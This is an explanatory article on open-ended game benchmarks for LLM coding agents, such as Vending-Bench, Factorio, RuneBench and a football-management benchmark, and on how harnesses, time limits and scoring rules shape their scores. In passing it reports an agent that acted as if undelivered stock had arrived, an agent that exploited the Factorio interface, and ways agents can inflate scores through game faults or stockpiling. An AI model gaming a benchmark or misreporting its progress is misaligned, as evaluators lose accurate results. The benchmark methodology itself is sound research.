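# Benchmarks of long-horizon goal pursuit and optimisation in LLM coding agents, and how to read their scores

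## What open-ended game benchmarks are and the terms needed to read them

In an open-ended game benchmark, an AI system plays a game or runs a simulated business that has no set end, and testers record how far it gets before a limit stops it. The systems tested are coding agents, which are language models that work in a loop, writing and running code or calling tools and seeing the results. Researchers use these benchmarks to study long-horizon tasks, in which early decisions affect the score only after many dependent steps.

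An open-ended score measures how much an agent achieved, on a task with no natural point of completion. Most tests of coding agents do have such a point. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built on bug reports from popular Python projects, the agent edits the code and a program then runs the project's tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Once it passes, further work gains nothing. If the same agent instead ran a shop with $500 in the till and was told to earn as much as it could before time ran out, no test would mark the job as complete. A higher balance would always be better, and the agent would have to work out for itself what to do next.

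The current line of these benchmarks began in February 2025 with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. A month later, *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) told agents to build the largest factory they could in the computer game Factorio. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) took optimisation problems, such as delivery routing, from a Japanese programming contest whose entrants keep improving their programs until the contest closes. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had agents write programs that compete against each other over many rounds. In 2026, *RuneBench* used the online role-playing game RuneScape, with a score based on how fast a character gains experience. The same year, the research group Epoch AI released *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which agents play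 an obscure board game ten times so that the testers can see whether practice helps. EBR-bench is only a borderline open-ended benchmark, since its score stops at 21 objectives.

### The agent, its harness and its limits

The agent loop is simple. In Factorio, the model writes a short Python program that places a mining drill on a patch of iron ore. The game runs the program and returns whatever it printed, or an error message, and the model writes the next program in the light of that. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the formal version. The history up to step *t* is

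h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t),

where each *o* is an observation, each *a* an action and each *r* a reward. The agent is a rule π(a_t | h_t) that gives the probability of each possible next action in view of that history. The agent never has the full state of the game in front of it, only the record of what it has observed and done, so a fact that drops out of the record cannot affect the next action.

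The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits. In CodeClash, the harness gives the model a command line and little else. For EBR-bench, Epoch AI has used both a plain harness with one agent and a more elaborate one whose head agent can assign games to up to four subagents. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a score applies to the combination. Some writers call the harness a "scaffold", and some use "evaluation harness" for the separate software that starts the attempts and grades them.

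A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state to the limit (Anthropic calls this a "trial"). The budget is that limit, set in time, money, game turns or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The unit varies between benchmarks. RuneBench limits time, and the task list in maxbittker's *runebench* has 15-minute and 30-minute versions. Vending-Bench caps the number of messages, so the number of simulated days the business runs depends on how the agent uses its tools.

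| Benchmark | One run | Budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, by Backlund and Petersson | One simulated business | 2,000 messages, fewer if the business goes bankrupt | Net worth at the end |
| Factorio, open play, by Hopkins and colleagues | One factory on a new map | 5,000 submitted programs | Value of everything produced |
| ALE-Bench, by Imajuku and colleagues | One contest problem | A timer that simulates the contest's length | Problem score and rank among human entrants |
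| CodeClash, by Yang and colleagues | A tournament of 15 rounds | 30 editing turns per round | Wins against an opponent |
| *RuneBench* | One skill in RuneScape | 15 or 30 minutes | Highest rate of experience gain |
| EBR-bench, by Epoch AI | Ten playthroughs of one board game | Ten playthroughs, of which the last two count | Better of the last two, out of 21 objectives |

Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once. Context compaction replaces a long working history with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* documents a version in which, once the history passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), the model writes a summary of where things stand and what to do next, and the software drops everything before it. Hopkins and colleagues condensed all steps more than 32 back into a 1,024-token report. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the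 documentation for the testing framework Inspect, also lists simple trimming as an alternative to summaries. Vending-Bench passed the model only the last 30,000 tokens and gave it databases for notes. These choices can affect scores a good deal. When Epoch AI compared two thresholds on EBR-bench in August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better at the lower threshold and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse.

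Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, and so how many tokens it uses. Developers can change it without changing the model, and OpenAI lets them do so partway through a conversation. The results table in ALE-Bench, for example, has a row for "o3-high", from which readers can infer little about how o3 performs at a lower setting. Under a time or token budget, more thinking per action has a drawback, because it leaves fewer minutes or tokens for the game.

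### Three abilities in one score

A score on an open-ended game benchmark combines at least three abilities. Keeping to a goal means the agent is still working towards it hundreds of steps later. Planning means accepting a short-term loss for a later gain. Optimisation means measuring a result and improving on it.

An invented game shows how they differ. It lasts 100 turns, and the agent must earn as many coins as it can by fishing. Fishing by hand at the nearest ground earns 1 coin a turn. Building a boat takes 20 turns, during which the agent earns nothing, but it triples every later catch. One of the other grounds yields twice as much as the nearest, but the agent must spend 10 turns on tests to find out which, again earning nothing.

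Agent A fishes by hand at the nearest ground for all 100 turns and finishes with 100 coins. It keeps to its goal but shows neither of the other abilities. Agent B builds the boat and earns 3 coins a turn for 60 turns, then drifts and spends the last 20 turns writing to a harbour office that does not exist, finishing with 180 coins. Agent C tests the grounds, moves to the best one and earns 2 coins a turn for 90 turns without a boat, so it also finishes with 180. An agent with all three abilities would build the boat, test the grounds and earn 6 coins a turn for the remaining 70 turns, finishing with 420.

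B and C have the same score but different faults. A harness with better memory might raise B's score but would not help C. Planning and optimisation overlap slightly, since C's ten turns of testing were themselves a small investment, but the distinction is clear enough to diagnose a run. The ranking also depends on the turn budget. If the game lasted only 25 turns, A would earn 25 coins, B 15 and C 30, while the all-round agent would earn nothing because it would still be preparing.

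Real runs show the same separation, though these examples come from models that are now old. Some of the models that Hopkins and colleagues tested could build simple automatic production lines when the task named a product, but rarely tried to when told only to build the largest factory possible. One of them made more than 300 wooden chests by hand. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently put resources into researching better equipment, and its production score rose by about half once it was using the new drills. On Vending-Bench, the same model ran a profitable business in its best run, but in its worst it acted as though deliveries had arrived when they had not, and tried to close the business down. Yang and colleagues found that models able to write competent programs were weak at optimisation, and often changed their code without checking whether the change helped. In each case the researchers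 learned this from the records of the runs, and could not have learned it from the final scores alone.

### Why designers turned to games

Games make scoring cheap and automatic. Factorio already tallies everything a player produces, so nobody has to grade the result. A real business keeps accounts too, but Li and colleagues note that real-world trials are costly, sometimes dangerous and impossible to reproduce, whereas a tester can restart a game from the same position as often as the budget allows. Playing can still be slow and expensive. Most Vending-Bench runs took five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens, and *RuneBench* names long running time as the biggest remaining problem in its task design.

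Consequences also accumulate in a game. A shop that places no order on Monday may have nothing to sell on Thursday. Backlund and Petersson deliberately made each sub-task very simple, so that they could attribute a failure to the length of the run rather than the difficulty of any one step. Length alone makes a run hard. If one step in a hundred went irreparably wrong, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 500 steps unharmed would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Real agents do far better because most of their errors are repairable. In the shorter Factorio tasks with a fixed target, 56% of the steps in *successful* attempts ended in a program error, and the agents recovered. An error message is easy to act on, so mistakes that produce no message, such as failing to place an order, are probably more damaging.

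The other attraction of open-ended games is that they leave room for scores to improve. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year, and they cannot exceed 100%. Output in Factorio runs from about 30 resources a minute in the early game to millions a second in the most advanced factories. In ALE-Bench, nobody can compute the best possible answer, so scores can keep rising even after an agent has beaten every human entrant. A single run can still have a limit when the scoring scale has none. The fishing game sets no maximum score, but an agent cannot earn more than 480 coins in 100 turns, and it can earn that many only by guessing the best fishing ground without testing.

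All of this assumes that success in a game tells us something about success elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) defends this assumption for learning, arguing that working something out from scratch is similar in a game and in a job. Newer models have done better than that title suggests. Epoch AI chose an obscure game so that models were unlikely to know it from training. RuneScape, by contrast, is famous, and RuneBench gives each agent a folder of pages from the game's wiki, so a good score depends partly on other players' discoveries. This makes RuneBench a better test of how well an agent works with a manual than of how well it works without one.

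### Playing a game and building one

Some benchmarks with "game" in the name test whether an agent can build game software, not whether it can play a game. *GameEngineBench* (La, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sets agents well-defined programming tasks inside the engines that run commercial games. The card game Slay the Spire has been used to test both building and playing. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recreate it as a text program and got a version that was mostly playable and somewhat broken. In SpireClimb, a benchmark listed among the reports on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, agents play the existing game and try to win.

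Building software and playing a game are judged differently. A specification defines when a piece of software is finished, and someone must inspect the result. METR's note adds that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer examination. When an agent plays a game, the game produces the score. CodeClash counts as play even though its agents spend their time writing software, because they are scored on the result of the contest rather than the quality of their code.

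### Questions to put to a reported score

Suppose a company announces that its new model earned 420 coins in the fishing game. A careful reader would ask these questions, roughly in this order.

1. What could the agent do, and for how long? A total of 420 coins in 100 turns is excellent. In 1,000 turns it is poor.
2. Which quantity is the score? It might be the total, the best rate in any short period, or a logarithm of either.
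3. What would a very weak agent and a very strong one have scored? Fishing by hand earns 100 without any cleverness.
4. How did people or rival agents do, and did they play under the same conditions?
5. Would another run give a similar result, and did every model have the same harness, compaction and reasoning effort?
6. What did the run cost, and would a cheaper model have come close?
7. How did the agent get the coins? It may have fished well, or it may have found a fault in the game that let it sell the same fish twice.
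8. If earlier models scored far lower, what changed between then and now: the model, the game's rules, or the amount of practice that developers gave the model on games like it?
9. What does the score support outside the game?

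## Designing the game, the code interface and the time limit

The designer of an open-ended benchmark must choose four things before any model plays: the world, how the agent acts in it, what information the agent receives, and the limit that ends a run. Each choice reveals some abilities and hides others. The Factorio Learning Environment is a good example because its designers documented all four choices and later changed some of them.

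### The world

A Factorio player starts on a map with deposits of iron, copper, coal, stone and oil. The player mines ore, smelts it into plates and feeds the plates to machines that make parts, which other machines turn into more complex parts, and so on up to a rocket. Laboratories consume some of these products as research, which unlocks better machines. Hopkins and colleagues give an approximate formula for the cost of research at tier *N*:

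C(N) = 1000 × 2^(N−1)

The first technology tier requires 1,000 units of resources and the fifth requires 16,000. Each tier requires slightly more than all the earlier ones combined, so an agent whose factory never grows soon waits a very long time for the next technology. The game rewards planning because the agent has to keep using output to expand its factory. If agents could craft items by hand as fast as machines make them, the game would mostly test persistence.

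The first version of the environment left out trains and logistics robots, which large factories rely on. No model in early 2025 got far enough to need them, but with a much stronger agent, testers could mistake a limit of the environment for a limit of the model.

### One production chain

In a worked example published with version 0.3.0 of the environment, Hopkins and colleagues show how early decisions affect later output. The agent must make 16 iron gear wheels a minute and works backwards from that target. Each gear takes two iron plates, so the factory needs 32 plates a minute. An electric drill mines 30 ore a minute, so the agent needs two. One assembling machine is enough, since it can make 90 gears a minute. The agent sets up a steam engine for power, places two drills with a furnace below each, and puts the assembling machine at least 20 tiles away.

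The agent has put a wooden chest at the output of each furnace, and the chests block the conveyor belt that should carry plates to the assembling machine. Its next program empties and removes both chests but fails because a third chest blocks the machine's input. Another program removes that chest, and the machine starts making gears.

Two drills supply 60 plates a minute, enough for 30 gears, so the assembling machine runs at a third of its capacity. Each extra drill and furnace would add 15 gears a minute until the machine reached full capacity at six drills. In a one-hour game, a third drill and furnace would yield 750 extra gears by the end if added at minute 10, but only 150 if added at minute 50. The agent had asked for a plot only two tiles wider than its two drills, so a third drill might need a separate site and its own belt. Spare capacity, timing and space matter a great deal when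 the goal is to build the largest possible factory, but they don't affect a task with a target of 16 gears.

### Acting through Python

The agent's Python programs can call 23 game commands. Ten look things up, such as the nearest ore or the contents of a chest, and 13 change the game, for instance by placing a machine or crafting an item. In one example from Hopkins and colleagues, a one-line program asks for the status of every stone furnace. The reply lists two furnaces that are working, one that needs ingredients and one that is out of fuel. A sensible next program would add coal to the furnace that is out of fuel and find out why no ore is reaching the one that needs ingredients.

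Variables persist from one program to the next, so an agent can save a drill under a name or define its own functions. However, a saved object only records the drill's state at the time it was saved. If the drill runs out of fuel a minute later, the saved copy still lists it as working until the agent queries the game again. Agents that rarely check end up building with outdated information about their factory.

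The designer also has to decide how much each command does. If agents had to use a mouse and screen, much of the test would measure how accurately they read images and click. If one command built a whole gear factory, the agent would have little left to plan. The Factorio interface falls between these extremes. A single command finds a route between two points and lays a belt along it, but the agent decides where the machines go and how much room to leave.

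Models in the first paper often placed machines too close together, and Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the models lacked spatial reasoning. That is plausible, but the agents worked from printed coordinates without a picture, which many people would also find hard. The designers outperformed the models in the same amount of game time and confirmed that each step towards a rocket was possible. The designers did not know whether a person limited to the Python commands could launch one in a reasonable time.

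An awkward interface can hide what an agent knows about the game, and sorting the agent's errors by type helps show when it does. In the version 0.3.0 tests, Hopkins and colleagues found that 97.7% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors came from mistaken beliefs about the game's state. But 21% of GPT-5's errors were invalid Python, which are little evidence of how well it understands Factorio.

### What the agent is told

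In the first version, the agent received a description of the commands, a guide with code examples for common situations, and a record of its recent programs and their output. It learned about the factory only by printing information, so the benchmark also tested whether it knew what to look at. Hopkins and colleagues found that print statements made up 43% of the lines Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, compared with 10% of GPT-4o's.

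Version 0.3.0 made this easier by giving the agent a report after every step that lists its machines, inventory, research and production rates. The agent now receives these figures even if it did not try to measure its output. The change is reasonable if the aim is to test building, but it removes part of the test of optimisation and makes scores from the two versions harder to compare. A designer can also give the agent too little information. If the agent has no way to discover a rule, its score will depend on lucky guesses.

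### Lab-play, open play and the limit

The environment has two modes, and the first paper set them up as follows.

| | Lab-play | Open play |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make one named product at a set rate | Build the largest possible factory |
| Start | Machines and materials supplied, all research unlocked | A newly generated map, with research still to do |
| Limit | 128 interactions with the game | 5,000 submitted programs |
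| Result | Pass or fail | Production score and milestones |
| Runs per model | Four on each of 24 tasks | Eight |

Lab-play mainly tests whether an agent can build a working production line, because the designers have already chosen the goal and unlocked the technology. In open play, the agent also has to choose its goals and decide when to invest.

Neither limit treats all agents equally. A program counts as one step whatever its length, and Gemini 2 Flash wrote 133 lines per program on average while DeepSeek-v3 wrote 37. Programs can also tell the game to wait, so two agents with the same number of steps may have had different amounts of production time. Hopkins and colleagues sensibly also plotted final scores against elapsed game time. A limit in real minutes, like RuneBench's, avoids this problem but penalises slow models. A limit that is too short makes investment pointless, as in the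 25-turn fishing game.

In lab-play, the agent leaves the factory alone for 60 seconds of game time after each step, and it passes the task if output reaches the target at any of these checks. It keeps the pass even if it later wrecks the factory. The wait is meant to prevent hand-feeding, but 16 gears need only 32 plates, which an agent could load into the assembling machine before the check began. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that many successful agents carried materials by hand or relied on stockpiles, and suggest higher targets to address this.

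### The production score

In open play, the score depends on a price for every item. Raw materials have fixed prices, such as 3.1 for iron ore and 3.0 for coal. For every other item *i*, the price is that of its cheapest recipe *r*:

V(i) = min over r of [ 1.025^(n−2) × Σ_j c_j V(j) + ln(e + 1) × √B ]

Here *c_j* is the amount of ingredient *j* in the recipe, *n* the number of different ingredients, *e* the energy the recipe requires and *B* the base cost of its ingredients. The first term carries the value of the ingredients into the product's price, and the second adds an amount for processing them. The bonus for complex recipes, which Hopkins and colleagues emphasise, is small, at about 5% for a recipe with four ingredients. Complex products are valuable mainly because each stage of the production chain adds to the price.

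The production score at time *t* is then

PS(t) = Σ_i V(i) × (P_i(t) − U_i(t)),

where *P_i* is the total amount of item *i* produced so far and *U_i* the amount used up. The subtraction prevents double counting, because two plates that go into a gear cancel out and only the gear's value remains. In one lab-play factory, raw materials worth 224 points became 40 plastic bars worth 352. If the products that laboratories consume count as used, as the formula implies, research lowers the score at first and pays off only through later output.

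Milestones are a separate count of the new kinds of item an agent has made and the technologies it has researched. They distinguish a varied factory from a large, repetitive one.

### Results on Factorio, then and since

Hopkins and colleagues tested six models in early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average success rate in lab-play, at 21.9%, followed by GPT-4o at 16.6%, DeepSeek-v3 at 15.1%, Gemini 2 Flash at 13.0%, Llama 3.3 70B at 6.3% and GPT-4o mini at 5.2%. Even the best models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when a product needed more than three ingredients. In open play, Claude's median production score was 293,206, against 54,998 for Llama. But Claude reached 28 milestones and Llama 26, so the gap in scores came much more from the scale of production than from its variety.

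Some runs went wrong in simple ways. GPT-4o once misused the same command for 78 steps in a row and received the same error message each time. In another run, GPT-4o mini found no resources, gave up, and asked for a reset more than 200 times.

These results are now out of date. By September 2025, Hopkins and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and reported the first successes in the harder half of the lab-play tasks. They still called the models "shockingly bad at playing Factorio" by human standards. The new figures used a more generous rule, which counted a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. In the old results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed seven of the 24 tasks (29%), but its average success rate was 21.9%, which shows how much such a rule can matter.

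The task set has changed too. The first version of the paper and the announcement *FLE v0.3* both report 24 lab-play tasks. The version Hopkins and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 has 33 bounded tasks across three settings. A lab-play percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which task set it refers to.

In *Prime Agent* (August 2026), Karten, Zhang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 play for seven days with a harness that could hand work to subagents. The agent researched 24 of the game's 196 technologies, was 71% of the way through another, and showed no sign of stalling. At one point a reset of the world cut its total from five technologies to one, but it recovered. This suggests much better persistence than in 2025, but it was a single run with a different harness, limit and measure of success, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier results. In another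 Factorio run, Karten and colleagues saw an agent exploit the interface, which is another reason to design the available commands carefully.

### Changing one design choice at a time

Factorio's successive versions changed several things at once. *FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026), a football-management benchmark, changes them separately. The agent runs a club in a simulated league, and the main score is league points. As a Coach, it picks the team and tactics; as a Recruiter, it also buys players; and as a Manager, it also sells players and controls the budgets. The clubs, opponents and scoring stay the same in all three roles.

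GPT-5.6 averaged 46.1 points a season as Coach, 58.1 as Recruiter and 46.8 as Manager. Zang compared the last two roles in 32 matched pairs of seasons and found a difference of 11.3 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The records suggest that the model scored lower as Manager because it was passive. It skipped 57.9% of its decisions in that role, including most of the matchday decisions it had previously handled well, compared with 1.1% as Recruiter. It made no invalid moves in either role. A benchmark with only the Manager role would have understated GPT-5.6's ability to coach.

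More frequent control did not help either. When agents could make substitutions and change tactics during matches, DeepSeek's Pro model averaged 9.6 fewer points a season and its Flash model averaged 3.4 fewer, though each figure comes from only eight pairs and the second could easily be noise.

The length of the run also affected the results. One combination of model and harness led another by 2.8 points in the first season and trailed it by 6.2 in the third. The early lead is about the size of its standard error, so the reversal is less certain than the later gap. In a ten-season test, the same combination peaked at 85.4 points in season three and fell to 47.1 by season six as its squad shrank. A three-season limit would have ended that run at its peak score and hidden the effect of neglecting the squad.

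### Writing a program that plays

An agent can choose every move itself or write a program that chooses the moves. Factorio allows both, since one program may place a single drill and another loop through a long series of jobs. In CodeClash, only the programs compete.

Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, tested both approaches with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model. Illegal moves had accounted for 78% of its losses in a chess competition. In the first approach, the model chose the moves and wrote a program to check them. If the checker rejected a move, the model tried again. A search procedure developed the checker by keeping several drafts, running them in the game and sending the errors back to the model to fix. The finished checkers prevented every illegal move in tests on 145 text games. With them, Flash won 56.3% and lost 38.2% of its matches against the larger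 Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games.

In the second approach, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that chose every move, and revised it based on the program's rewards. Over 16 one-player games, these programs averaged a reward of 0.870 out of 1. GPT-5.2, choosing its own moves, averaged 0.844 at high reasoning effort and 0.635 with reasoning off. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

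The comparison was uneven because the programs went through an average of 89 rounds of revision, with feedback from the same game they would later play, while GPT-5.2 had no such practice. The results were also closer game by game than on average. GPT-5.2 at high effort did better in five games, the programs in three, and they tied in eight. Lou and colleagues show that a small model with practice and a search procedure can match a much larger model without them, which is useful to know but is weak evidence of which model plans better.

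Gemini 2.5 Flash took no part in the play, so it would be misleading to say that it "planned" its way to 0.870. Any looking ahead happened while the model was writing the program, in the program's calculations, or through the search procedure that selected which draft to improve next. Someone who writes a strong chess program need not be a strong chess player. This distinction may not matter to a company that wants a job done, since writing a good planner is a valuable skill. But anyone claiming that the model itself planned should show how often it was called during the run and which decisions it made.

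A benchmark can also make the model do the planning itself. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) requires a complete plan in one piece of code, written before the model sees the result of any step. The player has to defeat a monster or craft an item in a small fantasy world, so the model must choose equipment, work backwards to the raw materials and put every action in order. The code may use loops only to repeat actions such as gathering, so the model cannot use it to search for a plan. This design cannot test recovery from mistakes.

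Anokhin and colleagues generated 844 tasks and used 180 of them to test 25 models. Grok 4 solved 91.7% and GPT-5 solved 83.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.2% without extended reasoning and 44.4% with it. Because the best model already scored above 90% in August 2025, scores on the basic tasks are probably not very informative about current models, but the benchmark also has harder variants.

### Prior knowledge and how to limit it

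A model may do well at a famous game because its training data includes writing about the game. Factorio players have discussed efficient layouts for years, so an agent that reproduces one may not have worked it out itself. Anokhin and colleagues make the same complaint about Minecraft and NetHack, whose rules appear widely in training data. Using an obscure game, such as the board game Epoch AI chose, reduces the problem until people start writing about the benchmark.

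Contamination means that the test material itself, or something close to it, was in a model's training data. The solution to a particular lab-play task would count as contamination, but ordinary knowledge of the game, such as the fact that gears need iron plates, would not. The Factorio environment has been public since March 2025, so the training data of newer models may include its commands and tasks as well as information about the game.

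Giving agents a guide, such as RuneBench's wiki pages, also changes the task, because they can rely more on reading and less on recall. HeroBench puts the relevant facts in the prompt and can add decoys, which are pieces of powerful equipment that the player cannot make because an ingredient is missing. An agent that picks the strongest item without checking its ingredients will fail. Lou and colleagues instead deleted lists of available moves from some games, so that agents had to learn the rules from feedback. Either choice is defensible, provided that it matches what the benchmark is claimed to measure.

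Designers have several ways to limit the advantage of having seen a game before.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Random maps | Memorising where things are | Recalling rules and good strategies |
| Hidden seeds | Practising on the exact test worlds | Practising on many similar worlds |
| Held-out scenarios | Tuning an agent to known goals and starting positions | Using general knowledge of the game |
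| Changed names or rules | Relying on remembered facts | Using skills learned from similar games |

A program generates a random world from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same world. Random maps therefore offer limited protection if the seeds are public. Zang invented all the clubs and players, so knowing real footballers is no help, but the paper lists its eight test seeds and the code is public. A developer could now practise on those exact leagues, so a fair test of a future model would need new seeds. Even with hidden seeds, a developer could train on thousands of other leagues from the same generator.

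Held-out scenarios go further by testing the agent on kinds of situation that were absent from practice, such as a club in financial trouble when the practice clubs were all rich. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) specifically tests how well knowledge gained in one version of a game carries over to new ones.

Changing a rule is probably the clearest test of whether an agent is relying on recall. Suppose a designer altered Factorio so that each gear needed four plates instead of two. An agent that copied the familiar two-drill layout would get 60 plates a minute and make 15 gears, one short of the target of 16. An agent that looked up the recipe, which the interface allows, would see that it needed 64 plates and place a third drill. Combining hidden seeds with a few altered rules would address most of the recall problem, but the game would no longer quite match the one people play.

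## Choosing the score: totals, peak rates and logarithms

The designer of an open-ended benchmark also has to decide which number to report, and that choice can change which agent wins on the same record of play. Max Bittker, the author of *RuneBench*, for example, changed its scoring rule after seeing how agents responded to the first one.

### How agents play RuneScape

Each RuneBench task assigns the agent one of 16 RuneScape skills to train, such as mining, cooking, magic or thieving. Actions such as felling a tree or cooking a fish earn experience points (XP) in the matching skill. Enough XP raises the character's level, and higher levels unlock better training methods. An agent training woodcutting might start on ordinary trees and later move to ones that give more XP per log.

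The agent plays by writing short TypeScript programs. According to the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, Bittker first tried having models look at the screen and click, but they were slow and often missed. He then wrote a library that gives programs the game's state as structured data and carries out their commands. For example, a program can check what the character is carrying and then tell it to walk to a particular spot. The wiki folder contains skill guides, item statistics, character locations and quest walkthroughs, which the agent can search at any time.

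Bittker improved the library by running a batch of agents, sorting their failures, and adding the features they had lacked. This is a sensible way to remove obstacles that have little to do with planning. However, the library may suit the models he used during development better than others, and scores from before and after a round of improvements are not strictly comparable.

The server imitates the 2004 version of RuneScape, but Bittker's *RS-SDK* documents some changes. Characters gain levels faster, never tire from running, and never meet the random events that the original game used to catch bots. Faster levelling makes preparation more worthwhile in a short run, and makes XP rates from the ordinary game a poor comparison for an agent's score.

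### Total experience or the best 15 seconds

Bittker's early tasks in *rs-bench* lasted 10 or 30 minutes and scored agents on total XP. He found that this penalised exploration, because the winning strategy was often to pick a simple activity and repeat it with as few pauses as possible. He therefore switched to scoring agents on their highest XP rate in any 15-second window.

A hypothetical example shows how totals and peak rates can rank two agents differently. The grinder starts at once and earns 100 points a minute for 30 minutes, finishing with 3,000. The planner spends 20 minutes reading, travelling and gathering equipment, then earns 250 points a minute for the last 10 minutes, finishing with 2,500. The grinder has the higher total, but the planner has the higher peak rate because it ends with a method that is two and a half times as productive.

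If both agents continued at the same rates, the planner's total would overtake the grinder's after 33 minutes and 20 seconds, so a 40-minute limit would have reversed the first result. Peak scoring is less sensitive to the limit, but the planner would score zero under either rule in a 15-minute task.

A drawback of peak rates is that, unlike totals, they don't penalise an agent for drifting from its goal once it has found a good method. In the fishing game, the agent that built a boat and later drifted into writing letters tied with the agent that found the best ground, at 180 coins each. By peak rate, the first agent would win by 3 coins a turn to 2, despite wasting 20 turns.

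Bittker reports that, as he wanted, winning runs under the new rule used many locations, tricks and methods as the character's level rose. This is an observation from the runs, not a controlled comparison of the two rules.

### Bursts and stockpiles

A 30-minute run contains 120 separate windows of 15 seconds, and the score depends on the best one. The tester multiplies the XP from that window by four to get a rate per minute. A one-off reward of 100 XP therefore adds 400 XP a minute to the score, even if the agent could never earn it again.

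Suppose an agent earns a steady 60 points a minute, plus a single reward of 100 that it finds by luck. In the 15-second window containing that reward, it earns 115 points, so its peak rate is 460 points a minute.

| Invented agent | Total after 30 minutes | Best 15 seconds, as a rate per minute | Best 5 minutes, as a rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinder | 3,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Planner | 2,500 | 250 | 250 |
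| Lucky agent | 1,900 | 460 | 80 |

The lucky agent has the worst method of the three but wins under the 15-second rule. A five-minute window puts it last and still gives the planner credit. The window's length in effect sets how long an agent must sustain a method for it to count. But with a longer window, an agent that found an excellent method with two minutes left would get only part of the credit.

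An agent can raise its peak rate by stockpiling, without any luck. When training cooking, it could spend 25 minutes catching fish and then cook them all in a row. The best window would cover only the cooking, so the score would leave out the time spent fishing. Stockpiling doesn't help when training fishing, because the agent earns XP with each catch. Peak rate therefore measures different things in different skills. A high peak in cooking may show that the agent can process a pile of ingredients quickly, but a reader would have to look at the run to learn whether it could keep itself supplied.

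PC Gamer's *MMO player grinds god-awful minigame tokens for 8 years* describes an extreme example from a human player, who saved up rewards from one RuneScape activity and cashed them all in at once, gaining 178 million XP in 49 seconds, or about 218 million a minute. Another player estimated that earning the rewards took roughly 4,800 hours, which would make the average rate about 620 XP a minute and the peak some 350,000 times the average. No agent could save up that much in half an hour, but saving up rewards would raise its peak rate in the same way.

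Whether the total or a peak rate is the better score depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A peak rate is a reasonable measure of whether an agent can discover a productive method, preferably with a longer window or with the total printed beside it. The total is the right measure of how much useful work an agent does in a fixed time. A peak rate could give a high score to a Vending-Bench business that had 15 seconds of strong sales and later went bankrupt. The total also suits three tasks in Bittker's early suite in which agents accumulated gold, with limits of up to two hours.

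### The clock, slow models and noise

"Fifteen seconds" can mean real time or game time, and these differ because Bittker ran the early version of the benchmark at eight times normal speed. RuneScape's server advances in steps of 0.6 seconds at normal speed. Fifteen seconds of real time would therefore contain 200 steps, or two minutes of play, while fifteen seconds of game time would contain 25 steps and pass in less than two real seconds.

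*RuneBench* gives the length of the window without specifying whether it is in game time or real time. The whole run almost certainly lasts 30 minutes of real time, although PlayGround.ru describes it as 30 minutes of game time. At eight times normal speed, 30 minutes of game time would take less than four real minutes, and Bittker complains of long runs and of agents that spend many minutes reading before they act. A run of 30 real minutes at that speed would contain four hours of play. The window is probably measured in real time too. This affects the score, since a method that earns 100 XP per game minute earns 800 per real minute at that speed.

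A fast server also puts slow models at a disadvantage. If a model thinks for one real minute, its character stands idle for eight minutes of play. Bittker tried shorter tasks to save time, but found that they penalised slow models and those that planned a lot at the start. Peak scoring reduces this penalty, because idle time between programs does not lower the rate in the best window. A slow model still gets fewer chances to test a method and revise it.

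Another drawback of long runs is that testers repeat them less often. One attempt at each of the 16 half-hour tasks takes eight hours, and five attempts at each take 40, though a tester can run several at once. Bittker acknowledges that the small number of runs and the complexity of the game produced noise and false negatives, and made comparisons between models less accurate. A false negative here is a run that makes an agent look incapable of something it can do, perhaps because one early program failed. Scoring by peak rate adds to the uncertainty, because the highest rate among 120 noisy windows tends to be a lucky one.

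### Averaging 16 skills with logarithms

Sixteen peak rates are hard to compare at a glance, so RuneBench combines them in a log score:

S = (1/16) × Σ_i ln(1 + x_i)

Here *x_i* is the peak rate in skill *i*, in XP per minute, and ln is the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm of a number is the power to which you must raise about 2.718 to get that number. For example, the logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, and the logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.6. Doubling a number always adds about 0.69 to its logarithm.

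Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the same score can take another form:

S = ln [ ((1 + x_1) × (1 + x_2) × … × (1 + x_16))^(1/16) ]

The expression in square brackets is a geometric mean, which multiplies 16 numbers together and takes the sixteenth root. To convert a log score back to XP per minute, a reader raises 2.718 to the power of the score and subtracts 1, which gives a kind of typical rate across the skills.

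The two means treat uneven results differently. For two skills with rates of 100 and 10,000 XP a minute, the ordinary mean is 5,050 and the geometric mean is 1,000. Doubling the weaker rate would raise the ordinary mean by 1%, while doubling the stronger rate would raise it by 99%. Either change would raise the geometric mean by 41%.

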